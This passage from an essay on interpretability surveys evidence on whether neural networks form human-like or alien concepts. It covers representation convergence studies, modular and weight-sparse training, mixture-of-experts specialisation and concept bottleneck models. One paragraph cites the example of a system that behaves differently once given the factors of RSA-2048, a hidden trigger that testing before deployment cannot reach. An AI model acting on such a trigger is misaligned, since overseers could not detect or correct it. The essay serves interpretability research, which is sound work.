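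That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain away the evidence. If unity comes with capability, the effects of the same kind of edit should spread further in stronger models, and the results he cites are from before 2023. It is also possible that the edit changed only one of several copies of a fact, in which case the model's knowledge really was scattered. Whether a world model is scattered or unified doesn't directly tell us if its pieces correspond to human concepts, since either kind could consist of familiar concepts or alien ones.

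### Do concepts become more human as systems improve?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, said he expected capable systems to develop features broadly similar to human ones, though not identical. He argued that a system trained on a narrow range of inputs can rely on features that work only on those inputs, and gave the example of an image classifier that seemed to have a detector for "lemon tennis balls". Such features should be less useful to a system that has to handle a wider range of situations, which should come to rely on features like objects, three-dimensional space, causes, wants and deception. He described part of this as raw intuition. When the interviewers asked why systems would not move past human features, he said that they eventually would, but that they would probably develop human-like ones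 first.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had a more detailed conjecture about the same path. Evan Hubinger reported it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), with the warning that this was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. It describes how legibility might change as models become more powerful:

1. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand.
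2. Somewhat larger networks are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and make do with muddled substitutes.
3. Stronger networks have room for the proper concepts, so they become clearer again. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet.
4. Around human level the trend reverses, as the concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

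Hubinger thought the final decline might result from relying on unaided human overseers, and that overseers with AI assistance could perhaps keep up. The curve is a sketch with no measured scale. A comparison between two image classifiers gives some support to its middle part but provides no evidence about what happens beyond human level.

Both views seem to assume that concepts lie along a single line, with human ones somewhere in the middle. But concepts can differ in many ways at once, and there may be several routes from poor predictions to excellent ones. A network's mistakes could help distinguish these possibilities. If its concepts were less developed versions of ours, we would expect its errors to look like a young child's. If it makes errors that no child makes and avoids ones that every child makes, it is probably on a different route. "Human level" is also hard to place on one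 line, since current systems far exceed people at some tasks and lag behind at others.

Even a small share of alien concepts, ones that people lack, may be enough to prevent people from understanding a system's decisions. Suppose that explaining a decision requires ten concepts and that people share 90% of the system's concepts. If the alien ones were distributed at random, all ten would be familiar in only about 35% of decisions, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If a third of the concepts were alien, the figure would fall below 2%. Real systems would not mix their concepts at random, and an overseer could sometimes ignore an alien concept that had little effect. But to know that it had little effect in a new situation, she would need to understand something about what it does.

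Some concepts depend on the world much more directly than others. Trees form a recurring pattern that any observer of Earth has reason to notice. The concept of betrayal depends on how people think about loyalty, so it is useful only to a system that deals with people, which can use it to predict what they do next. Even if the system's concept predicts people's reactions, it may differ from theirs in unusual cases, and human values involve many concepts like betrayal.

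*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the extreme case, where a system's own concepts cannot faithfully express human ones at all. The system could not robustly represent what people's instructions mean. If it cared about preserving "humans", its concept of them might include things we would not call human. Interpretability would at best find weak correlations that fail to generalise.

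### Do networks come to resemble one another?

There is more evidence on whether networks converge with each other than on whether they converge with people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the photographs and text that networks are trained on.

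Huh and his co-authors mainly measured the similarity of two networks by comparing neighbours. For each photograph, they listed the k other photographs whose activations were closest in one network, did the same for the other network, and calculated the fraction of photographs the two lists shared. They compared 78 vision models this way, and the models that did well on a standard collection of visual tasks resembled each other more closely than the weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

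They suggest three causes. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Consider learners that judge whether two observations a and b tend to occur close together. With enough data, a certain family of such learners ends up with activations f for which

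f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

The right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together. If images and captions both correspond one-to-one with events in the world, these frequencies are the same for both, so the two learners arrive at the same similarities.

Even if this held perfectly, we still wouldn't know which concepts the networks have. Rotating all the activations changes neither the products f(a) · f(b) nor any input's list of neighbours. Two networks could therefore have identical similarities between inputs and still divide the space into different features, as Systems A and B did with rectangles. Matching similarities make shared concepts more likely, because a tight cluster of dog pictures makes any learner more likely to treat dogs as a group, but they don't show that either network does so.

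The measured agreement is also modest, though above chance. Alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the expected overlap for unrelated networks as k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of items. With the 1,024 image–caption pairs and ten neighbours that paper used, following the original protocol, this comes to about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that the networks share 1.6 of ten neighbours on average, against 0.1 by chance. Some of the shortfall from complete overlap may come from what captions leave out, since Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave better alignment.

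Gröger and colleagues' main criticism concerns other measures, which compare the whole arrangement of the data rather than just the neighbours. They identify two ways in which these scores can rise without any real convergence:

- Wider networks, which have more neurons per layer, get higher scores by chance when the number of test items is limited.
- Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

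To correct for both, they shuffled the pairings so that captions no longer matched their images, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity that clearly exceeded the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA, a common global measure of similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the networks increasingly agreed about which items were close together but not about how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

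Later work disputes how much the correction shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the upward trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. It also responds to *Back into Plato's Cave*, which found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger test sets and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. At least part of the collapse occurs because a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as the set grows. The ten photographs closest to a given photograph of a dog might show other dogs in a set of a thousand, but dogs of the same breed in the same pose in a set of a million. Two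 networks can easily disagree about which of those are closest while agreeing about dogs in general.

Some evidence beyond images and captions comes from *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which examined systems that predict how a visual scene will change. It found that different visual front ends came to share some structure, within limits that depended on the architecture. Landau and Keren raise a more basic difficulty, which is that a similarity score doesn't establish what the similar states are about. Some of the reported alignment could also reflect spurious correlations. They think a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account how systems use their representations in particular tasks.

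### Do networks come to resemble people?

Networks could all represent something in the same way and still differ from people, as the networks that learned to add with sines and cosines did. Testing whether networks share human concepts therefore requires comparing them with people. Huh and colleagues did this for colour, reproducing an earlier finding that the distances between colours in language models closely follow the distances that people perceive. They then used photographs, without any text, to arrange colours by how often they occur near each other, and got roughly the same arrangement.

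This suggests that a learner can arrive at something like human colour categories without copying people's descriptions. But digital cameras record three colour channels chosen to suit human eyes, and people decide what to photograph, so the photographs are not neutral data. A learner with infrared or ultraviolet sensors might well group surfaces differently. Huh and colleagues also cite studies in which vision models matched people's judgments of which images look alike, even without training to imitate human perception. Those studies have the same limitation if the images come from human photographers.

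*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the relations among concepts in language models stayed much the same across contexts. The models also converged on a shared structure, and how closely a model matched that structure predicted its performance on other tasks. These results make it less likely that the models were relying on surface features of particular sentences. They are evidence that the concepts are stable and shared across models, but such concepts could still differ from human ones.

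Language models may have human concepts because they learn from human writing, rather than because those concepts are natural abstractions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that text reflects people's compressed picture of the world, and that a system that learns to predict text will reproduce this picture rather than the world itself. On this account, a language model has the concept "promise" because people write as if there were promises. Image models and language models would have similar concepts because both learn from things that people made and selected. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

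These explanations could all be true, but they have different implications. If systems learn human concepts because of how the world is structured, they should keep them even when they learn mainly from experiment, simulation or their own experience. If the concepts come from human data, systems may lose them as they learn more from other sources. A language model might also use human concepts mostly to predict what people say, and different ones for its own calculations. This would be hard to detect from similarity scores, which measure how the system arranges its inputs rather than what it does with them.

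Systems that learn without human examples are especially informative. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, yet it contains correlates of human chess concepts. This is some of the better evidence that a task can lead different learners to the same concepts. However, people invented chess, and a game with fixed rules and a clear winner gives learners less freedom than most situations outside the game.

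### Concepts that people have no word for

In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a public debate from September 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie pointed out that, in the AlphaZero work available to him, researchers had found when the system learned concepts that chess players already used but had not discovered any new ones. A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for, so successful probes don't show how much of the system the probed concepts leave out.

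Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, agreed that many researchers wrongly assume they will find human concepts. He compared this to recording the transistors in a laptop and asking which of them belong to the web browser. He argued that it would be better to work out how the transistor states map onto program code, and only then look for separate programs. He thought something similar was possible for neural networks, because a network that does well on new inputs must be running an algorithm with a fairly short description. He noted that people might be able to find this algorithm even if nobody has seen it before, as they did with the fast Fourier transform.

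Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, which partly answers Segerie. The study suggests that at least some machine concepts are new to people but can still be learned, which neither probing nor similarity scores could show.

It is less clear how far this extends. The four participants were among the best chess players in the world, and weaker players might have learned nothing from the same positions. The study could also include only concepts that the researchers were able to extract and find examples for. And a player can get better at choosing moves without grasping the concept exactly as the network uses it, or being able to explain it. An overseer would usually need to say when the concept applies and predict what the system will do as a result, in areas where answers are harder to check than a chess move.

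Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts. Once people have learned a concept, a word lets them refer to it, teach it to others and notice when they disagree about a case. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people can learn machine concepts, so their argument isn't evidence that people can. It is encouraging that students now learn about entropy and inclusive genetic fitness, concepts that nobody had for most of history. However, people came up with both concepts themselves, so these examples are biased towards concepts people can learn.

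A concept may also be unfamiliar because it is too large rather than too strange. Segerie suggested that some of a chess program's endgame skill might consist of memorised cases with no short description. Bushnaq replied that such parts would be relatively easy to understand, because we could treat them as a database and concentrate on how the program selects what to look up. That would tell an overseer what kind of mechanism the program was using. But if a concept consisted of ten thousand cases with nothing simpler in common, she could learn a name for it and still have to use the program to check whether it applied to a given position.

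## What is found inside networks that are modular?

### The case for training networks to be modular

Even if a network's concepts don't become recognisable by themselves, its developers could train it to be easier to understand. Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this in a 2020 online essay. He assumed that powerful systems would be large neural networks and that developers could not test them on every situation they would meet. For example, nobody knows the factors of a very large number called RSA-2048, so no training run can include them, but a system could behave differently if someone finds the factors and gives them to it as input. Filan wanted developers to be able to work out before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try to, which requires understanding its mechanism. He hoped that training could favour understandable networks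 without much loss of performance, and he was working on how to make networks modular and how to find their modules.

Rohin Shah replied that this would be far too expensive. He roughly estimated that training an image classifier on a standard data set cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years, or $2.5 million, trying to understand one. That is 50,000 times as much, though he listed several adjustments that would reduce the figure. If networks were modular, the cost of understanding them might grow only in proportion to their size. Shah expected it to grow faster, because modules that make sense to people may be hard to identify even when they exist. He also pointed out that he had a lot of training in computer science and still didn't understand mechanistically how a laptop works, although people had designed it in parts and written good teaching materials about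 it.

Filan answered that the companies that make laptops understand them well enough. One person can understand the memory and another the processor, and neither has to follow every gate. If a module only roughly matched its developers' description, they could retrain it to fit. He hoped that the remaining errors in different modules would be unrelated, so that they would make the system perform worse without combining to cause a catastrophe.

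He also argued that the resources needed to train a network grow faster than its size. According to a paper on language models, a model's error falls as C^−0.05 with compute C and as N^−0.08 with the number of parameters N. If we set these equal, C grows as N^1.6, so the resources needed to understand a network could grow that fast too without becoming a larger share of the total. Shah thought this estimate was reasonable. But it doesn't help if understanding starts out needing 100 times the resources of training, and Filan agreed that a factor of 100 was probably too much.

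Shah gave up the laptop example, but the discussion usefully distinguished two ways to make a modular network. Engineers developed laptops gradually and understood the parts as they went. Developers could build networks in the same way, one understood module at a time, though Shah thought they would then struggle to compete with developers who trained whole systems at once. They could instead train a whole network with some pressure towards modularity and then work out what its modules do, which Shah compared to studying a laptop that fell out of the sky. Most research on modular networks is of this second kind, so it matters a great deal whether people can recognise the modules that training produces.

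### Measuring and inducing modularity

There are three main ways to look for modules. The first is to divide the network's graph into densely connected groups. The usual score is

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of neuron i's connections, m is the total for the network, and δ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the strength we would expect by chance. For two groups with equal totals, Q is simply the share of connection strength inside the groups minus one half. If 90% is inside, Q is 0.4.

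A second method is to learn a mask, which is a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero, so that the remaining network still performs one chosen function. If the masks for two functions keep different weights, the functions use different parts of the network. A third method is to ablate a suspected module and check which abilities suffer. Graph clustering can find modules without any prior idea of what they do, but it doesn't show their functions. Masks and ablation link a part of the network to a function, but only one that a researcher has thought to test.

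Researchers can also make networks more modular by penalising long connections, forcing most weights to be zero, or dividing a layer into separate "experts" and adding a router that selects which of them process each input.

Early findings were mixed. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) reported that trained networks typically divide into clusters more easily than untrained ones, and often more easily than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This comparison was statistical and did not identify what the clusters were for. A follow-up by Hod and colleagues (2022) tested whether such clusters were more coherent than random sets of neurons.

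In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used masks to link particular weights to particular functions. They found that common networks fail to reuse the same part when they need the same function again. This is a problem for Filan's plan, because a developer who understood one copy of a function would still have to find and understand the others. Masks defined by tasks also can show only that a task depends on a part, not that the part represents a concept.

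*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises connections according to their length. This made structure easier to see in diagrams of, for example, networks that had learned mathematical formulae. In such cases, the person judging the modules by eye already knows the formula, which makes the structure much easier to recognise.

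### One module for each direction of movement

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to reward. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and moved an agent around a small grid. In one version, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, one on a flat grid and the other on a three-dimensional grid.

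Each connection added roughly log(d|w| + 1) to the training penalty, where w is its weight and d is the distance between the neurons it joins. Because of the logarithm, one strong connection adds less to the penalty than two weak ones of the same total strength, so training tends to remove connections. The procedure also periodically swapped the positions of neurons within a layer if this shortened the connections.

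The standard algorithm for maximising Q did not divide these networks well, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. Soligo and colleagues therefore made a second grouping, based on which neurons' activations rose and fell together. They then merged the original groups to make them more isolated and to match the second grouping more closely. Each resulting module handled one axis, such as left–right or up–down. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, because both needed it.

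Soligo and her co-authors first inferred what the modules did from their inputs and outputs, then tested this by changing the weights. When they set all the parameters of one module to −50, forward and backward moves fell by 83%. The same change to a module in another network reduced up and down moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of that module's parameters made the agent move the wrong way. The ratio of successes to failures after an up or down move went from 37:1 to 1:103, while setting the parameters to −50 gave a ratio of 9:1. The modules were less clearly separated in a network trained with a weaker penalty. One module controlled up and down moves fairly well, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

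These modules match a human concept, and the interventions show that the agent's behaviour depends on them. But the concept was already present in the inputs and outputs. The network received each object's position as separate coordinates for each axis, and its actions were steps along those same axes. The requirement to keep connections short therefore favours connecting the left–right coordinates to the left–right actions. The experiment doesn't show whether a network that received camera images, or coordinates mixed together as in System C, would also form a module for each axis.

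Even in these small worlds, average reward was lower at the point where modules emerged, by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task. However, the networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters, so they took less compute to run.

The same penalty was useful in the video game Pong even though it produced only one module. The diagram of the network showed strong connections from the opponent's position. The network was relying on this input because the opponent always followed the ball, so the policy would have been fragile against an opponent that played differently. After the researchers removed the input and retrained the network, it did only slightly worse. Because the inputs had names, the researchers could notice the flaw without interpreting anything in the middle of the network.

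### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) interpreted the middle of a network. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

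The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each required a choice between two possible next tokens (words, symbols or pieces of words). One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and other internal units, called a circuit, that could still do the task when all other units were fixed at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

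Small circuits need not be meaningful, so the researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The one for quotation marks works as follows:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, whether single or double.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
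4. The model outputs the matching mark.

The researchers named these units themselves and checked the names by changing activations. "Quotation mark" and "type of quotation mark" are concepts that any programmer has, so in this case modular training produced parts that people recognise. These concepts are also close to the tokens the model reads, which makes them easier to find than concepts that no token stands for. Some units had the same meaning across all the training text, but others responded to different things outside the task.

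A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It seems to represent a more abstract concept, how deeply the list is nested, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. On that description, two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average (0.1) as one among 10, although only the first list is nested. A person who understands nesting would not confuse the two lists just because one was longer.

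Gao and colleagues used this description to predict the model's mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list made it close only once. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism. They also show that the label "nesting depth" is slightly misleading, because the model uses a quantity that matches the human concept only in typical text.

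Gao and co-authors were less sure of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns it a value, and later uses the name to look up that value's type. This resembles how a person might search back through the code, but the individual units were only partly interpretable.

The circuits for harder tasks were also harder to separate from the rest of the network. The four main components for quotation marks had 41 connections, nine of which belonged to the circuit. The six main channels for nested lists had 283 connections, and smaller components that the description left out had another 1,217. The researchers thought they could have understood the quotation-mark circuit without choosing a task beforehand, but probably not the nested-list circuit. This fits Shah's worry about the effort required fairly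 well, although two circuits are too few to estimate how fast that effort grows.

Gao and his co-authors also estimate that sparse models are inefficient by the range mentioned earlier, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on leogao's forum announcement of the work (2025) to ask how the method could scale to the goals and principles a system uses for important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. One possibility is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. In preliminary experiments, Gao and his co-authors trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of "type of quotation mark" and mapped the change onto the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the wrong mark.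 A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

### Can each remaining weight be explained?

Researchers chose the three circuits for their simplicity, so these circuits may give too favourable a picture of the whole network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by sampling non-zero weights at random from layers of four models. They removed each weight in turn, found where in a text this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. Examples include "the token is 200, 201 or 202" and "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

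To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, and keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of the text, because a rule that covered everything would automatically meet the 75% threshold. They then repeated the test on text they had not used to write or choose the rule.

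| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so comparing them is the most informative. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description, but about 90% still had none. Weights with the largest effects were more likely to have one, and roughly a quarter of them did in the sparse models. A weight may lack a reliable description because it does several unrelated things or because the contexts in which it matters are hard to describe briefly, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

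The rules mostly describe tokens and their neighbours. Some weights in the story model mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted", and that grouping is close to a human concept. But a rule about when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes, so a person could understand every rule and still not know how the model chooses the next word.

No person judges the individual weights in this procedure. A language model proposes the rules, and an automatic score determines which are accepted. This partly answers Shah's point about cost, but Filan had wanted to avoid relying on a machine-learning system for interpretation unless people had already made that system transparent and verified it. The score reduces this problem because a bad rule should fail on new text regardless of its source. However, the score does not measure whether people would understand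 a rule in the sense the language model used it.

### Modules without specialised neurons

Many networks that look tangled may already have modules, in which case sparse training would not be needed to create them. Saha and colleagues, who look for such modules with a change of basis, distinguish three levels of modularity:

- Unit-level: reordering the neurons is enough to separate two functions.
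- Orthogonal: a rotation of the activations separates the functions.
- Linear: an invertible linear map separates them, and its directions need not be at right angles. The researchers limit how unevenly the map can stretch the activations.

Each level includes the ones before it.

Saha and her co-authors found their clearest evidence in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The networks were trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. Two of the tasks were to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus and to report the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers trained the map so that each block of new coordinates contained enough information for its own task. They then set one block to zero at every step and measured performance on both tasks.

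In networks with one kind of activation function, 74% of neurons already specialised in one of these two tasks. With another kind (tanh), only 30% did, and removing the neurons that seemed to belong to one task also damaged the other. These tanh networks scored 0.00 on how cleanly the tasks could be separated when the researchers selected neurons by their specialisation, and 0.08 with the best reordering they could find. A rotation raised the score to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. This is a causal test, and it shows that a network can have separable functions even when most of its neurons don't specialise in one of them. However, the researchers defined the tasks that the modules match, so the test doesn't show what concepts, if any, the network uses inside each module.

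For vision models, the researchers looked for separate subspaces for content, meaning the objects and layout of a scene, and style, such as texture and colour. They trained the map on pairs of images that shared one but not the other. In one vision transformer, they looked at each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. When the map only reordered neurons, neighbours in the style subspace were 1.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content subspace. This rose to 7.2 times with a rotation and 16.1 times with a linear map. The corresponding figures for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other vision models they tried gave similar results, but style was hard to separate in the ResNet family.

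Language models showed the same general pattern for grammar and meaning. The researchers separated the two using paraphrases and pairs of sentences with the same grammatical template. They note that the result for meaning is less surprising than the one for grammar, because paraphrases often share many words.

Saha and colleagues chose the human concepts "style" and "meaning" in advance and trained the map to find them. The results therefore show that the models' activations can be divided along these lines, but not that the models' own processing is divided this way. The paper reports control experiments to show that the map did not simply create the separation. But its main tests on vision and language models measured which inputs lay close together, which is evidence that the information can be read out, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers suggest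 removing the content subspace and checking whether this impairs object recognition but not texture judgments.

Brain scans provide some independent support for the division. The style subspace was better at predicting activity in early visual areas, and the content subspace was better for higher areas involved in recognising objects. But style and content are broad categories, and a developer who could fully separate them would still not know whether the model had a concept of a pedestrian.

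### What do experts specialise in?

Separate experts are the only method for inducing modularity that is common in the largest language models, where developers use them mainly to save computing power. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router gives each expert Eᵢ a weight gᵢ for the current token x. It sets most of these weights to zero, so the layer's output y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) depends on only a few experts. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as biology or law. Some researchers have found that the router still selects certain experts more often for particular subjects, while others have found that its choices depend mostly on the token itself or on grammar.

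Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts specialize in tasks that are narrower than a subject like biology. They first trained probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, on neurons in 12 models. A single neuron inside an expert was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, whereas in dense models it usually took several.

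There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. The researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, so a model with more experts had more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They partly address the first concern by showing that a dense model did worse than a mixture-of-experts model of about the same total size. The second concern remains, although it matters less if we treat the router and the expert as one unit.

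They then had a language model label hundreds of whole experts, based on the 20 passages where each expert had the largest effect. To test each label, another language model used it to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. The experts included one that closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one that completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine". Others were extremely narrow, such as one for the administrative geography of Iran and one for the rules of a role-playing game.

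To test whether the labels described what experts do, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 experts and used each label to generate 20 new sentences. An expert that completes idioms, for example, should promote "room" after "the elephant in the". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on sentences written for other experts. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone, but the test measured how much an expert contributes to a word without removing the expert to check whether the model would still predict the word. The labels also come from the passages where an expert had the largest effects, so they may not describe what it does the rest of the time.

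People can understand labels like "closes LaTeX brackets", but most of these labels name an operation on text. A few experts come closer to a human concept, such as one that promotes legal and technical words in patent documents. The tests don't show whether that expert represents what a patent is or has only learned which words tend to appear near "patent".

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that experts are not always the right units of analysis. They ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to the output on text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code, accounting for how strongly the router weighted each neuron's expert. Two samples of text from the same area shared 58–74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different areas shared 15–24%. Random sets of that size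 would share about 6%.

The neurons specific to one area were spread over several experts, and most of those experts also held neurons for other areas. But between 13% and 23% of experts held a disproportionate number of a given area's neurons, and the router tended to prefer those experts for text from that area. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since an expert can favour medicine without being dedicated to it. Common tokens that appear in every area account for some of the overlap between areas. When Zhou and his co-authors looked only at tokens the areas shared, most of the difference between areas remained, so the specialisation does not simply reflect vocabulary.

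Here the choice of data sets determines what counts as an area, and nobody interprets the individual neurons. Removing the top neurons for an area harmed the model's performance in that area, which shows that the model uses them. But which neurons ranked highest also depended on the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subjects shared only about 35% of their top neurons, while samples in the same format shared 61–67%. A set of neurons labeled "medicine" may therefore partly reflect the format of medical exam questions. To find out whether it contains anything like the concept of a disease, we would need to compare texts that differ in their medical content but are otherwise as similar as possible.

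Zhou and colleagues also followed models through training. During pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, the ranking of neurons kept changing even where the ranking of whole experts looked stable. The correlation between neuron rankings at successive checkpoints was 0.84–0.94, compared with more than 0.99 during the later stages that adapt the model for use. An expert can therefore remain equally important while the neurons that matter most inside it change, so a label that was accurate halfway through pre-training might not be by the end.

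## Does building named human concepts into a system guarantee that it has them?

People or language models name the experts and circuits in a trained network after looking at what those parts do. Designers can instead choose the concepts first, give each one its own part of the system, and train that part on examples that people have labelled. If any transparent, modular system is bound to contain human concepts, it should be one built this way.

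### Answers computed from named concepts

Pang Wei Koh and co-authors introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It consists of two functions. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a classifier head f turns those scores into the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The training data need labels for both the concepts and the answer. For each photograph, for example, people record whether the animal or object has fur, hooves or wheels, and whether it is a dog, a horse or a car. The encoder is usually a neural network that nobody can follow, but f can be as simple as a weighted sum.

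Suppose f scores "horse" as fur + 3 × hooves − 4 × wheels, and "dog" as 2 × fur − 3 × hooves − 4 × wheels. A horse is standing in long grass, and g gives 0.9 for fur, 0.1 for hooves and 0 for wheels. The score for "horse" is then 1.2 and the score for "dog" is 1.5, so the model answers "dog". A person who looks at the three concept scores can see that the one for hooves is too low. If she sets it to 1, the score for "horse" becomes 3.9 and the score for "dog" becomes −1.2, so the model answers "horse" without retraining.

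This is much more than an ordinary network offers. The system can reach its answer only through the concept scores, and a person can calculate in advance how correcting a score will change the answer. The labels also tie each score to human judgments. If the encoder is accurate, people can read the concept information out of the system and the system demonstrably uses it, so the two weaker claims about having a concept hold.

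It is less clear that the system applies "hooves" to the same things that people do. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, point out that the encoder remains a black box. A score named "has stripes" may depend on a background or texture that happened to appear with stripes in the training photographs. Testing the score on similar photographs would not reveal this.

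### Scores that carry extra information

Many concept bottleneck models give the label predictor, f, soft scores such as 0.93 rather than a yes or no for each concept. Suppose the encoder gives "hooves" a score of 0.02 for every dog and 0.04 for every car. Both scores round to zero, which is correct because neither has hooves, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But f can learn to distinguish dogs from cars using the hooves score alone, a problem researchers call leakage.

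*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c is the yes-or-no version of the concepts, ĉ is the soft version, y is the answer and H is the remaining uncertainty. If the photographs show only dogs and cars, in equal numbers, then "no hooves" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer. The soft score removes it, so the leakage is one bit.

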